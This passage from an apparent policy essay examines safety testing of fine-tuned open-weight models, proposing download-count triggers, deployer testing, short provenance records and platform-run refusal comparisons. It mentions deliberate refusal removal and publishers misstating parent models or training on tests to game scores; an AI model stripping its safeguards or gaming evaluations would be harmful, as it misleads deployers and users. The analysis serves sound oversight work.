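Even the original developers mostly fall short of what some researchers recommend. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluation practices were largely designed for closed models and fail to account for the particular risks of open weights. They proposed four approaches, PE1 to PE4, and reviewed 37 open-weight model families released from January 2025 through April 2026. Only one family fulfilled all four, and most fulfilled none.

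The review, published by the American research institute RAND, covers model families rather than the much larger number of derivatives. Fine-tuners usually have less money and fewer specialists than the developers in the review, so their testing is unlikely to be better on average. Few of the model cards that Han and Takahashi surveyed mentioned a safety intent or measure, which is consistent with this. A model may have been tested even if its card doesn't say so, but the next user then has nothing to check.

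### Should fine-tuners have to test their models?

The best argument for placing a duty on fine-tuners is that they can find a loss of refusals earlier and with less work than anyone else. They have the parent model, the derivative and the training data, and can run the tests before anyone downloads the result. If they don't, every clinic or bank that uses the model has to run the tests itself or go without them. A basic comparison might use 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts on both models, for 2,000 responses in total.

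This is still a burden for a student who uploads an experiment that 20 people will download. Somebody has to set up the test and explain the results, and a legal duty would add the risk of a penalty for mistakes. Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, argue that evaluations should provide meaningful information about risk without imposing an excessive burden. They write about the most advanced models, but the principle matters even more for a hobbyist.

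A duty would also do little about deliberate misuse. Someone who removes refusals on purpose can publish under a false name, move to another platform or share the files privately. The people most likely to comply are those who meant no harm. The duty could still help, since much of the drift is accidental, but it has to be light enough that honest developers don't stop publishing.

If the law replaced the compute threshold with a limit on lost refusals, a fine-tuner would have to test the model to find out whether the law required them to test it. Some other trigger has to come first, such as the number of users or the kind of service.

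Popularity is a reasonable trigger for upkeep duties because use is concentrated in a small share of models. Most models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, so a duty that began at 200 would spare most publishers. But it would begin late, since many people try a new model in its first few weeks. For sensitive uses such as medical advice, it would be better to expect the deployer to test the model before launch, regardless of its download count. The deployer knows its users, earns money from the service and can delay the launch if the results are bad.

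For everyone else, a short record might be enough if it names the exact parent model, describes the training data, and states which safety tests the publisher ran, if any. Even a note that no tests were run is useful to a clinic, and a student can write one in a few seconds. Signatures and bills of materials could make the record easier to verify, but publishers can start without them.

### Checks by the hosting platform

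A platform could do some of the testing itself. It already holds the derivative's files and often its parent's, and could run the same prompts on both models and score the answers with the same judge. The results would be easier to compare than scores that thousands of publishers measured in their own ways. The platform could also keep part of the test private so publishers could not train on it.

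At about 2,500 new models a day, testing every upload on 1,000 prompts would produce 2.5 million responses daily. This overestimates the load for language models alone, since many uploads are other kinds of models. If the platform tested each model only once it reached 200 downloads, and 14.4% of uploads eventually did, the load would fall to about 360,000 responses a day. The platform would also have to reuse or add results for the parent models, but this would take little extra work because many derivatives share a parent. Large models would still take a lot of compute to run.

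Removing every model that scores badly would be a mistake. Casper and colleagues note that platforms already struggle to find and remove models that break their rules, and automatic tests would add false alarms. Some publishers also share models without refusals for legitimate research, such as testing safety repairs on a weakened model. A label showing the change from the parent model would inform users and let them decide. The platform could remove only models whose makers clearly intend harm.

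Users may take a good score on a label as approval for any purpose, and a publisher may name the wrong parent model to make the comparison look better. In many cases a platform could check the claimed parent from the weights, but it could not see the system prompt, guard or documents that a deployer later adds, all of which affect the answers. The clinic would therefore still need its own test on eating disorders, especially since a general set of 500 harmful prompts might contain only a handful on that subject.
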